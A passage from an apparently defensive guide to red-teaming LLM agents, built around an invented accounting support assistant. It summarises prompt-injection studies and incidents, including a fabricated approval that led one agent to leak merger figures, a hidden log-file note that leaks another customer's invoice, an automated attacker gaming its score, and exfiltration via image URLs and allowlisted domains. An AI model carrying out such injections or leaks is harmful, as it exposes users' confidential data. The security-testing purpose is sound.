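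These percentages depend heavily on the rules. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. But the agent had only one turn to respond, so nobody could escalate gradually. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, which doesn't cover gradual attacks such as NVIDIA's frog-boiling.

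Newer models resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all the original models and two others. The attacks worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The low success rates that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.7 are consistent with this, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

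The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, says that Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, most recently in August 2026. The report also announces a three-week contest with prizes for indirect injections against the harnesses of real products. This should address a weakness of the earlier competitions, whose simulated tools lacked many of the permissions and checks that attacks on real products must get past. Reflection is one of the contest's sponsors, so its description of the contest as the most realistic so far is not independent.

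### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues compared human and automated attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to make a model produce content its developer forbids. Earlier tests of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero, but those tests usually used fixed lists of old attacks. When the attackers could adapt to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90 percent.

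One automated method, a search attack, keeps a pool of candidate injections. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro uses some earlier attempts and their results to write eight new ones. Software plants each candidate in the target's environment, a second model grades the outcome from 1 to 10, and the most promising candidates return to the pool. The researchers also ran a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed injections into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

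Both people and the search attack were tested on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them within 800 queries. But up to several hundred people worked on a scenario, whereas the search attack was run only once and might well have done better with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

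A company that hires one tester should therefore give more weight to the 75 percent than to the 100 percent, though even the 75 percent came from one unusually good person. Some of the human successes may also have been very rare. The paper lists a success rate of 0.0 percent of submissions for a few pairings of model and defence, so either their success rates were rounded down to zero or those pairings were not among the 29.

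Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed data from Crucible, a free site where users try to make protected models reveal secrets or break rules, covering 1,674 users and 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand. The success rate was 76.9 percent for fully automated attacks and 63.1 percent for attacks that mixed the two methods.

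Crucible's users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script may be better attackers anyway. The researchers also had to infer the method from patterns in the data. One rule counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which put the most persistent users in the automated group. Persistence matters a great deal on Crucible, where fewer than 2 percent of queries succeeded but users eventually solved almost half of the challenges they tried. The lower score for mixed methods could mean that people turned to scripts after failing to solve a hard challenge by hand. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and employs the researchers, also offers an automated red-teaming service.

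The type of task probably explains some of the disagreement. Many Crucible challenges have a fixed answer that software can recognise immediately, which suits a method that tries many variations. Manual attacks were sometimes about five times faster on challenges that rewarded a creative idea. Nasr and colleagues set their attackers a messier problem, in which an agent had to read the planted text while doing other work and then take a particular action.

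### What each contributes

Automation is useful for running large numbers of tests. Replaying the saved attacks from the later Gray Swan competition against 15 models took close to 40,000 runs, which no team would want to do by hand. Repetition matters because a model can respond differently to the same input, and many of the saved attacks failed when the researchers replayed them against the model they had originally broken. A program can also generate hundreds of variants of a known attack, which helps testers find out whether a repair fixed the underlying problem or only blocked one wording.

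People are better at finding a new idea worth varying. The most widely effective attack in that competition told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented fake controls for it. With minor changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 examples came from one participant. Studying only the average participant would miss people like this, and a small team might not include one.

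Domain knowledge also seems to help. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined teams of AI agents working on conventional security puzzles and concluded that fully autonomous teams were "only as good as their domain knowledge". One human team gave its AI system only the original puzzle text, and the system did no better than the autonomous teams. These puzzles don't involve persuading an agent, so the result applies only loosely here. Still, a tester who knows how the accounting company handles refunds could invent a believable ticket that an outsider wouldn't think of.

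People also have to judge whether an attack worked. In the work by Nasr and colleagues, one automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which proved nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. The automatic scoring in their human competition also sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals.

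### When an agent runs the attack

The argument for human testers has often been that they are creative, and the 2025 comparisons used attacking models that are now out of date. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test, using a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios in ten independently developed applications, including a coding agent, a banking assistant and an email assistant. The benchmark measures automated red-teaming services, and each scenario has a success check that does not rely on the service's own report of its results. The first results cover two attacks by one service, Promptfoo, which used the model GLM-4.7 to write its messages.

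In one scenario, Promptfoo posed as a colleague in a company's group chat and tried to obtain figures from a confidential memo about a merger. A private agent held the memo, and Promptfoo could talk only to a different assistant in the group. The assistant refused three times but said it would need to see authorisation. Promptfoo then invented a quotation from a project lead approving the request, and the assistant accepted it without checking. The assistant couldn't find the private agent in its directory, so Promptfoo told it to send a message directly. It did so without mentioning who wanted the figures or that there had been any dispute. The private agent read the memo, including its warning that only management could see it, and returned all three figures, which the assistant posted in the group.

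The attack took five messages. It combined a false context with gradual escalation and chained several small failures: an unverified approval, an open channel between two agents, and a request with no stated source. The attack was good by a human tester's standards, which makes it hard to argue that only people can invent a pretext, interpret a refusal and adapt.

The other attack, on a coding agent called Letta Code, failed. Promptfoo posed as a colleague of the developers who used the agent and tried over ten messages to make it reveal a secret key. At one point Promptfoo persuaded the agent to test the key against a server and report the result. The test produced an error, which Promptfoo used as an excuse to ask for the full request, including the key, but the agent refused again.

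The success check found none of the protected credentials in the agent's replies and recorded the attack as a failure. But the agent's first reply had included the key's length and part of its hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the key. A reviewer might consider even that too much to tell a stranger. The check didn't count it because its designers had set it to look only for the credential itself.

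Zhou and colleagues warn that a failed attack doesn't show that the application is secure, because the service may not have been good enough to find the weakness. A skilled person might have succeeded against Letta Code, but the study included no human attackers. It also reports only two runs, and the agent that disclosed the memo used the same modest model as its attacker.

The evidence supports a narrower role for people than the 2025 comparisons suggested. An automated attacker can now improvise within a scenario, at least against some agents, and letting it try first takes few resources. In *GreyZone*, however, people decided that the memo was confidential, who counted as an outsider, what the attacker could touch, and what would prove a leak. If they had overlooked the open channel between the two agents when designing the scenario, Promptfoo might never have been able to exploit it.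 Human testers are most valuable for setting new goals, examining near misses, and attacking targets that automation has failed to break.

### Disagreement over what red-teaming is

The people who do this work understand it in different ways. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse collections of attacks on language models. Twenty of them saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They cared about how many attacks succeeded, how much of the space the attacks covered and how varied they were. The other two saw it as detecting unacceptable content, with definitions of harm fixed in advance and labelled examples to measure against.

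A team that is searching would try to find as many different tickets as possible that make the support assistant leak something, but it can fill its report with variations on one trivial leak. A team that is detecting would first list the forbidden disclosures and then count how often they occur, so it can miss any harm that isn't on its list.

The practitioners also disagreed about what counts as a successful attack. Some models refuse a request and then fulfil it later in the same answer, and others give bomb-making instructions that are wrong and would harm nobody. With an agent, testers can settle some of these disagreements by using a success check to detect what changed in the test replica, but somebody still has to decide which changes are harmful.

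Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identify three blind spots. Practitioners often ignored the setting where people would use the model and rarely asked who in particular might be hurt. Nineteen of the 22 also used only single messages, which would rule out the gradual escalation that worked well for NVIDIA's testers and Promptfoo. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although several thought it would help.

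Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students, and the researchers excluded projects about security exploits, so professional testers of agents may well have different habits. But they can also easily overlook who might be hurt. If an application emails an invoice to a customer's former business partner, a security tester could mistake that for a normal success, particularly if the partner's address is still on the record. An employee who has handled disputes between former partners would know to test for it.

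## How a combined programme is set up and run

A team benefits from that employee's knowledge only if somebody asks her before testing starts, so a combined programme begins with a list of outcomes the company cannot accept. The team then builds a replica in which testers can safely try to cause those outcomes, and software that detects when they succeed.

### Deciding what must not happen

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 test operations by Microsoft's AI red team. They advise testers to start from the harm an application could cause and work backwards to how someone might cause it. A team that starts from a list of attack techniques is more likely to produce findings that have little to do with real risks.

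The harm a failure could cause depends on what the application can do and where people use it. The same model could help people write stories in one product and summarise patient records in another, where a failure would matter far more.

For the support assistant, the team would first list the assets, meaning anything worth protecting. These include customers' invoices and contact details, the database password and the server that runs the scripts. The team would then describe the unacceptable outcomes narrowly enough for a program to detect them:

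- An email contains invoice data that belongs to a different customer.
- A customer's contact details change without an employee's approval.
- A working credential appears in a chat reply or an email.
- A diagnostic script reads a file outside its own folder, or connects to a server that isn't on the allowlist.
- An invoice goes to a former business partner whose address is still on the record.

To detect the email to the former partner, someone has to invent a customer with a disputed address and record in advance that nothing may be sent there.

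The list should also cover accidents. Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, and they think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker obtains it. For example, an honest customer might mention that her sister company had the same export problem last month, and the assistant might include the sister company's invoice in its reply.

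A company with several AI products must also decide which to test first. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the security foundation OWASP, gives priority to applications that handle sensitive data, face customers or trigger business actions. The support assistant meets at least two of these criteria, so it would probably be tested well before a tool that sorts internal documents.

### Rules of engagement and legal permission

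The rules of engagement set written limits on the test. OWASP suggests they cover the test environment, approved tools, data handling, communication, emergency procedures and any permissions the team needs. For the support assistant, the rules might allow testers to file tickets as three invented customers, type requests as an invented employee and run any command in the replica's shell. Real customers, colleagues' accounts and the live mail server would be out of bounds. The rules should also state who can stop the test and what the team must check before each run.

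The rules should cover some awkward situations in advance. For example, if a developer copies a live configuration file into the replica by mistake and a tester finds a real password in it, the tester should report the password without trying it, even though trying it would be the quickest way to find out whether it works.

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so testers need written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The accounting company can permit attacks on its own software but not on the systems of its model provider, cloud host or email service, so the team has to read its contracts with those suppliers and ask them about any unclear terms. OWASP warns against using other companies' AI systems without proper contractual safeguards. It also advises against testing with real users' data unless the users have consented and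 the team has anonymised it. The team can avoid needing real data by inventing customers for the tests.

The company's security staff may notice the attacks and respond as if they were real. One solution is to give the schedule to a single contact, who can tell colleagues whether an alarm comes from the test. Telling the whole department would make it harder to test whether the organisation detects attacks, which OWASP also recommends. OWASP's example is many small attacks that each stay below the alarm threshold but together form an unusual pattern.

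The team must keep its findings confidential too. Until the developers repair a flaw, the report can be used to exploit it, and the transcripts may contain the system prompt and details of the company's defences. The team should limit access to the people who need it and set a date for deleting whatever is no longer needed. If a flaw is in a supplier's product, the rules should specify who tells the supplier and when the testers may discuss the flaw publicly.

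### Choosing testers and looking after them

OWASP's list of skills for a mature team ranges from security testing and prompt engineering to social science, ethics and clear writing. Few companies can hire a specialist in each. A small team for the support assistant might have one person who is good at manipulating models and another who understands databases, networks and sandboxes. A support employee could supply realistic tickets and judge the replies, and a developer could explain how the tools work.

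The languages testers know also matter when choosing them. OWASP describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot in which testers asked about the legal blood alcohol limit for driving. When they asked in English, the chatbot gave the limits of English-speaking countries. A team that tested only in Japanese would have missed this. If the accounting company has customers in several countries, at least some of the testers should write tickets in those customers' languages.

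Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. This separation gives developers less influence over what counts as a finding, but it can slow the work if the two groups communicate only through reports. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may do more to make attacks expensive than a single round of red-teaming.

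Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in *Red teaming for gen AI harms* that either a model's developer or the company deploying it can lead a red-team exercise. The model's developer may have tested it already, but it doesn't know that the support assistant can read every invoice, so the accounting company still has to run its own test. It could hire outside testers, who are less likely to share its own developers' assumptions. OWASP publishes criteria for evaluating vendors of AI red-teaming services and tools.

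Testing can be distressing. Microsoft's testers have held long conversations with chatbots while playing people who had lost a loved one or wanted to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing material, and that they need to be able to step away and get mental health support. The support assistant should produce much less of this material than a chatbot for the general public. Even so, a manager could let testers decline a scenario without giving a reason, and rotate unpleasant scenarios so that nobody spends a week on them.

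### Building the replica

Developers can copy each of the application's tools in one of three ways. A simulated tool returns an invented answer and does nothing else. A stand-in service does the work of the real one, but with invented data and no connection to the outside world. The most realistic option is to install the real service in a closed network with its own test accounts.

| | Simulated tool | Stand-in service | Real service in a closed network |
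|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when the assistant sends an email | Software replies "sent" and does nothing | A test mail server checks the address, stores the message and delivers it to nobody | A copy of the company's mail system delivers the message to a test mailbox |
| What the test can miss | Permission errors, rejected messages and faults in the real service | Differences between the stand-in and the live service | Anything that depends on the internet or on real users |
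| Main safety risk | A developer leaves one tool connected to the live system | A stand-in forwards requests to a live service by mistake | A copied live credential, or a forgotten route out of the network |
| Most useful for | Thousands of quick repetitions | Most work by human testers | Final checks before a release |

A test of whether one customer can get another's invoices is better run on a stand-in database with the same software, accounts and permissions as the live one than on a simulated database. The stand-in avoids two errors that a simulation can cause. A simulation that returns any record the assistant requests will show a leak that the real database might have prevented, and one that returns only a few prepared records may miss a leak that the real database would have allowed.

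A team can combine the three methods. For the support assistant, it might use stand-ins for the database and mail server, and an exact copy of the live sandbox. The model is harder to copy if another company hosts it. The replica then needs a route to that company, and everything in the prompt leaves the closed network. This is another reason to use only invented data.

A closed network can also make a test too easy to pass. Suppose a hostile script tries to send a file to an attacker's server. In a replica with no internet connection, the script will fail even if the live product's allowlist would have let it through. The team should put a mock version of the attacker's server inside the closed network and apply the live product's egress rules to traffic sent there. If the file arrives, those rules have a gap.

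OWASP recommends including different types of users and normal patterns of use. A replica with a few hundred routine tickets about forgotten passwords and late invoices would be more realistic than an empty one with a single hostile ticket. The team should also restore the replica to a saved starting state before each attempt. Otherwise, an address that one tester changed could make another tester's later attack succeed.

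Toloka's *AI agents under attack* describes a large project of this kind. Toloka, which sells red-teaming services, tested an agent that operates a computer through browsers, spreadsheets and local files. It built offline copies of social media sites, financial dashboards, coding forums and other environments, and wrote more than 1,200 scenarios covering over 40 categories of risk. At least two experts reviewed each scenario. The client kept the environments and evaluation scripts so that it could rerun the tests. The page is the vendor's own account and doesn't name the client or give an attack success rate, so it is useful as a description of the method but doesn't show how well the method worked.

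### Planting secrets

Next, the team plants secrets in the replica. Each invented customer gets an invoice reference that appears nowhere else, so if customer B's reference turns up in an email to customer A, the team knows which record leaked. The team puts a different secret in each place an attacker might reach, such as the database, the script folder and the system prompt. The secrets should look ordinary, because the model might handle a reference called "TEST-SECRET-1" differently.

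An attacker can sometimes use a credential without ever seeing it, as Promptfoo did when it got Letta Code to test a secret key. A planted password should therefore work on a stand-in service that logs every login, so the team can detect misuse even if the password never appears in a message.

A simple search for the secret will also miss altered copies. The assistant might translate the text around a number, split the number across two messages or encode it as different characters. The team can search for common encodings and fragments as well as the full string. It can also give invented customers unusual invoice totals, so a summary such as "they owe about 41,000" can be traced to one record.

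The search needs testing before anyone relies on it. One team member should email a planted secret through the replica and confirm that the search detects it. Another should process a batch of ordinary tickets and confirm that the search flags nothing.

### Attacking one part or the whole

Testers can now attack, but they must first choose how much of the product to include. Tests of different parts answer different questions.

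| Test | What the testers attack | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | The model, with a hostile ticket in its prompt | How often does the model request a harmful action? | Whether the action would work |
| Application only | The harness, tools and permissions, with the shell switched off | Can a ticket make the product misuse its own tools? | What hostile code could reach |
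| Sandbox only | The sandbox, using test programs and no model | What can a hostile program read, change or contact? | Whether data can leave by email or chat |
| Compromised model | Everything after the model, with the tester writing its tool calls | What could an attacker do with complete control of the model? | How likely an attacker is to gain that control |
| Whole product | The complete replica, from ticket to outgoing email | Does a realistic attack cause harm? | Whether an attack that nobody tried would succeed |

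Even if the model refuses 99 percent of hostile tickets and the sandbox blocks every test program, neither test covers the database permissions or the mail tool.

Microsoft's experience supports testing the whole product. Models alone made up only 24 percent of the products its team tested, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers used prompt injections in less common languages to learn about an application's internal functions. The testers then planted text that made the model write a script calling those functions, and had the application run it to extract private user data. Testing only the model could have shown that it would write the script, but not that the script would reach the data.

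In another operation, the fault was in an outdated component of a video-processing application, not in the model. A malicious video file could make the component contact internal systems. The developers removed this flaw by updating the component. They also moved it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources, which should limit the damage from future flaws.

Teams that use automated attack tools need to isolate them too. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) found that a hostile target could take over the operator's machine through 10 of 12 popular tools.

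### Starting from a compromised model

Security testers often run what OWASP calls an assumed-breach test, in which they start with some access to the system instead of spending time getting in. OWASP suggests this test for AI applications that are deeply embedded in a company's processes. In an LLM-based application, the natural starting point is a model that already follows the attacker's instructions.

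This test applies the advice to assume that an injection will succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers should assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, including any private information in its prompt. Pasquini and colleagues likewise recommend designing the surrounding system as if the model were malicious.

To run the test, the team replaces the model with a small program that lets a tester write the tool calls. The harness handles these calls exactly as it would handle the model's. The tester then tries the most harmful permitted use of each of the support assistant's tools, checking, for example, whether the database tool can return every customer's invoices, whether the mail tool can send to an outside address, and whether any tool can change a customer's contact details. For each harmful call that succeeds, the company has to add a deterministic control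 or explicitly accept the risk.

This test takes little effort because nobody has to persuade a model, and the result rarely varies between runs. It also stays valid when the company changes models or someone invents a better injection. OWASP similarly notes that when testing filters, writing the test cases by hand can be more efficient than trying to make the model produce malicious text.

But the compromised-model test can't show how hard the real model is to manipulate. A team that relied on it alone might spend months closing a route that attackers could almost never use. The team could also miss harm that involves only permitted actions, such as a rude or misleading email to the right customer. Tests with the real model show how easily a ticket can exploit what the controls allow.

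### Confirming the effect

A team could have another model read each transcript and judge whether the attack succeeded. This is convenient, but a transcript is weak evidence of what the agent changed, and the attacker's text might manipulate the judging model too.

In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) used success checks instead. They built an automated attacker for coding agents and tested it on 810 requests in 27 risk scenarios, such as deleting a sensitive file. The target agent ran its code in a Docker container. Afterwards, a script written for the scenario inspected the container and recorded one of three results: the agent refused, the agent tried but the harmful effect did not occur, or the attack succeeded. A deletion attack failed if the file was still there, even if the agent said it had deleted it.

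Agents often attempted the harmful requests but failed. OpenCodeInterpreter, one of the agents tested, refused 14.7 percent of the original requests and carried out 55.5 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, it did not refuse, but the harm did not occur. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have reported an attack success rate of 85 percent. The error would have been even larger for another agent, MetaGPT, which refused 2.5 percent of the requests and caused the intended harm in 25 percent. A careful model judge would catch some of the failures, because error messages often appear in the transcript, but a script that checks for the file requires no interpretation.

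Using the success checks, Guo and colleagues also found that several standard jailbreak techniques did no better against OpenCodeInterpreter than the plain requests, and one reduced the success rate to 29 percent. They explain that these techniques aim to prevent a refusal, whereas a successful attack on a coding agent must also result in working code. Their own attacker received the result of each check and the reason for it, such as the file still existing, and used this to revise its next attempt. It succeeded in 72.5 percent of cases, including 82 in which all the other methods had failed. In one case from Microsoft's *RedCodeAgent*, a shorter account of the work, the coding agent refused two requests to delete a system file and then complied with a reworded one, and the check confirmed that the file was gone.

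Most of the agents in the study are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study also could not use scripts to check success in every test. Two other sets of tests asked agents to write malicious code, where the harm was in the text itself and there was no missing file or changed record for a script to find. The researchers used a model to judge the results in one set and keyword matching in the other.

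A low attack success rate may also mean only that an agent lacks ability. Zhu and Yang (2026) point out in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* that weaker models may be unable to complete an attacker's task. A team comparing models for the support assistant should therefore also measure how well each one handles ordinary tickets, or it might choose the least capable model and mistake its failures for security.

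### Near misses and human judgement

Zhu and Yang argue that testers should also record how far a failed attack got. They write out the sequence of tool calls that an attacker would need, then measure how much of it the agent completes. For the support assistant, the sequence might be to look up the wrong customer, open her invoice, copy it into an email and send it. If the mail server rejects the message, the success check records a failure, even though the attack got past the model and the database permissions and only the mail server prevented the leak.

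Zhu and Yang used this measure to train a model that writes injections, and tested it in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated workplace tools. In tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the model's attacks succeeded 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for the best automated alternative. This suggests that near misses contain useful information for an attacker, which human testers can also use by noting where each attempt stopped. Because someone must write out the harmful sequence in advance, the method works best for outcomes the team has already listed.

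Somebody still has to read transcripts for harms that aren't on the list. In Toloka's process, software flags possible breaches and security experts review every flagged case. This removes false alarms, but the page doesn't mention experts reviewing unflagged cases. A team could read a random sample of those, along with all the attempts that nearly succeeded.

Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can judge simple matters, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. The support assistant's replies can also be hard to judge. For example, it might tell customer A that "another catering firm on your street" had the same fault. No planted secret has leaked, but a support employee might know there is only one catering firm on the street.

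### One finding from ticket to regression test

An invented example shows how the stages fit together. A tester files a ticket as customer A and attaches a log file about a failed invoice export. The tester has hidden a note among the log entries, written to look like company procedure, that instructs the assistant to include customer B's latest invoice in the reply for comparison. The tester then logs in as an invented employee and asks the assistant to resolve the ticket.

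The assistant reads the log, looks up both customers and emails customer A. The first two paragraphs of the email explain how to repair the export, and the third contains customer B's invoice. The mail server accepts the message because it is going to the address on A's record. The assistant tells the employee only that it has sent the customer a fix.

The success check searches the stored email, finds B's planted invoice reference in a message to A and raises an alert. The tester restores the replica and repeats the attack 20 times, succeeding 6 times. She then removes the hidden note and runs the ticket another 20 times. B's invoice never appears, so the note very probably caused the leak.

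The team now ranks the finding as critical. OWASP offers four levels as a general guide, from critical for risks that need immediate attention to low for minor issues to track. The attack worked in only 6 of 20 attempts, but a customer can file as many tickets as she likes, and at that rate, ten tickets would have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The attack also needs no mistake by an employee and could expose any customer's invoices.

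Microsoft's red team records the attacker's procedure separately from the weakness that makes it possible, which helps in choosing the fix. In this case, the procedure is the hidden note, and the weakness is that the assistant's database account can read every customer's invoices, even while the assistant is working on one customer's ticket. If the developers treated the note as the problem, they might add a filter for similar wording or tell the model to ignore instructions in log files. Either change could lower the attack's success rate, but a tester could probably find another wording that works.

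The developers therefore remove that permission. A token broker limits the assistant to the records of the customer who filed the ticket, so the database rejects the assistant's request for B's invoice.

The fix also stops employees from using the assistant to compare two branches of the same business, which they sometimes did. The testers can explain the risk, but someone responsible for the product has to decide whether to drop the feature or rebuild it with an approval step. If the developers rebuild it, the testers have to attack the new version too. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that fixes can introduce new risks, and recommend repeated cycles of attack and repair.

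The tester retests the fix by running the original ticket again and then trying to get around the new restriction. She might look for B's invoice in an old ticket or in the diagnostic script's output. A colleague who didn't find the original flaw should also try, since he may think of other ways around it.

The team then turns the finding into a regression test, which runs automatically after each change to make sure that an old fault has not returned. The test has three parts:

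1. It restores the replica, submits the saved ticket repeatedly and searches all outgoing email for B's planted secrets.
2. It bypasses the model, requests B's invoice directly with a token for A's ticket and expects the database to refuse.
3. It submits an ordinary ticket from A and expects a useful reply containing A's own data.

Each part can detect a problem that the others miss. If a developer accidentally restored the old permission, the saved ticket might not reveal the mistake, because a new model might ignore the hidden note. The direct request to the database would reveal it. The saved ticket might expose a leak by a route other than the database. The ordinary ticket would detect an assistant that had stopped answering altogether, which would otherwise pass.

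The test with the saved ticket needs to be repeated many times. OWASP gives the example of flagging an attack as a potential vulnerability if it succeeds after 15 attempts. Even 15 may not be enough, because an attack that works one time in ten has about a 21 percent chance of failing every time. The direct request should need only one run, because the database permission does not depend on what the model writes.

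The team also saves the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools with the test, partly so that outsiders can check the result later.

### When to test again

OWASP treats red-teaming as a continuing activity and recommends reviewing its scope when developers update the software, when the model gains new capabilities or when people start using the application differently. For the support assistant, different changes call for different tests:

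- *A new model or system prompt.* The team replays every saved attack, and human testers spend some time looking for new ones. If another company hosts the model, the team should ask how it will learn about updates.
- *A new tool or a wider permission.* A tester repeats the compromised-model test for that tool and checks whether it makes any old near miss dangerous.
- *A change to the sandbox, the proxy or the allowlist.* An engineer reruns the sandbox-only tests, then a few attacks on the whole product.
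- *A new source of text.* If the assistant starts reading customers' websites, anyone who can edit those websites becomes a potential attacker, so the team has to revise its list of attackers as well as its tests.
- *A new kind of user.* Letting customers chat with the assistant directly would turn a tool for trusted employees into one that strangers can question for hours.
- *A real incident or a newly published attack.* Testers try the same idea on the replica, adapted to the assistant's own tools.

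Changes to the system around a model can affect its behaviour even if the model stays the same. OWASP cites a master's thesis in which adding document search made a system more factual but less emotionally intelligent. A developer who connected the support assistant to a library of help articles might consider that a harmless improvement and not think to tell the testers.

The company can set its regression tests to run automatically whenever a developer changes the code, the prompt or the configuration, so that nobody has to remember to run them. Human testers are too expensive to call in for every small edit, so they could return for larger changes and on a fixed schedule. The schedule matters because attackers keep learning even when the product hasn't changed.

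## Which harms isolation contains and which it does not

Before each round of tests, a team should work out which harms the sandbox prevents. Testers should spend most of their time on the remaining harms, which need other controls.

### A two-part test

No published standard defines when isolation contains a harm. As a working summary, it does so when two conditions hold:

- *Path condition:* every path from the model's output to the thing harmed crosses an enforced boundary, which works the same way whatever the model writes.
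- *Rule condition:* the rule at that boundary separates the harmful action from the permitted ones.

Suppose a hostile ticket makes the support assistant run a script that tries to read the server's password file. The sandbox contains this harm because the script can open files only through the kernel, and the kernel blocks access to every file outside the script's folder.

Suppose the ticket makes the assistant email customer B's invoice to customer A. The message must pass through the mail server, so the path condition holds. But the rule condition fails, because the server checks only that the address is on A's record and the harm is in the attachment. The server therefore sends the message.

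If a path has no boundary, developers can close the path or add a boundary. But a stronger sandbox doesn't help if the rule is too coarse. For example, replacing a container with a virtual machine wouldn't fix the problem with B's invoice.

The table applies the test to the support assistant, assuming that each boundary works as its designers intended.

| Harm | Path from the model's output | Boundary | Verdict | What else helps |
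|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the host machine | A command changes files or settings outside the sandbox | Kernel or hypervisor | Contained, if the sandbox has no writable host folder | Prompt updates and escape tests |
| Exhausted resources | A command fills the memory, or the agent keeps calling its model | Limits on the sandbox, which don't cover model calls | Partly contained | A cap on steps and spending in the harness |
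| Theft over the network | A program sends data to an outside server | Egress proxy | Contained for unlisted destinations, but not for permitted services that can pass data on | Narrower rules for each permitted service |
| Theft through the chat window | The model writes a secret in its reply | None | Not contained | Keeping secrets away from the model, and checking replies |
| Misuse of an authorised tool | The model makes a tool call that its permissions allow | The tool's permission check | Not contained | Narrower permissions, and approval for rare, serious actions |
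| Harmful text or advice | Someone reads the reply and acts on it | None | Not contained | Output checks, and review by someone who knows the subject |
| Unsafe code later merged into a product | A developer moves the code out of the sandbox and runs it elsewhere | None once the code has left | Not contained | Code review and security tests before the merge |
| Poisoned memory or files read by a later session | The agent saves text that a later session reads | Deletion of the sandbox | Contained only if nothing survives the session | Read-only instructions, and notes labelled with their source |
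| Effects on third parties | The agent sends a message or changes a shared record | The tool's permission check | Not contained | Limits on recipients and volume, and approval |

### Damage to the machine and its resources

Isolation handles damage to the host better than any other harm, and models seem poor at preventing that damage by themselves. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, with six different models. The agent was supposed to work inside one folder. In the baseline tests, the researchers logged commands that reached outside the folder but did not block them.

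Three scenarios used different methods to try to make the agent access system files outside the folder. On average, the agent's defences stopped only 17 percent of these attempts. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which did best across all the study's attacks, stopped only a third. Shan and colleagues explain that a request for a file in an unusual place looks like ordinary work, so a model that judges requests by their purpose does not detect a problem. A kernel only has to check where the file is. The researchers therefore recommend running such agents in containers or virtual machines.

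Limits on memory and processors contain most attempts to overload the machine. But one of the OpenClaw scenarios gave the agent a task with no natural end, such as listing every possible test for a function. Each step is legitimate, and the harm comes from the total. Much of the cost also falls outside the sandbox, because the harness keeps sending paid requests to a model. The support company could have the harness stop after 40 model calls per ticket, which would restore both conditions.

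### Data that leaves by a permitted route

NVIDIA's testers extracted secrets through the chat window, which is the clearest example of a path that isolation left open. Strict egress rules stopped them from sending data directly over the network, but the rules didn't cover the chat, where the testers could read any secret the model had access to and wrote out.

A filter on an agent's replies can stop secrets from leaking, but the agent can reword or encode a secret to get past it, so keeping secrets out of the sandbox and the prompt is more dependable.

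Data has also leaked from commercial products through services that their own rules permitted. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An outsider sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later drew on that email, it placed confidential data in the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. The email got past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions. Microsoft also allowed images only from listed domains, but the image request went to a listed Microsoft service that would fetch any address it was given, so the data reached the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

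Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The Cowork leak through Anthropic's own servers had a precedent. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that hidden instructions could make Claude save a user's earlier conversation to a file and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's code tool was using a default network setting called "Package managers only", but the short list of approved domains included Anthropic's own, as Underhill (2025) reports in *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*. The company PromptArmor demonstrated the Cowork leak about three months later, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. A company with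 several agents should probably test all of them against each new attack.

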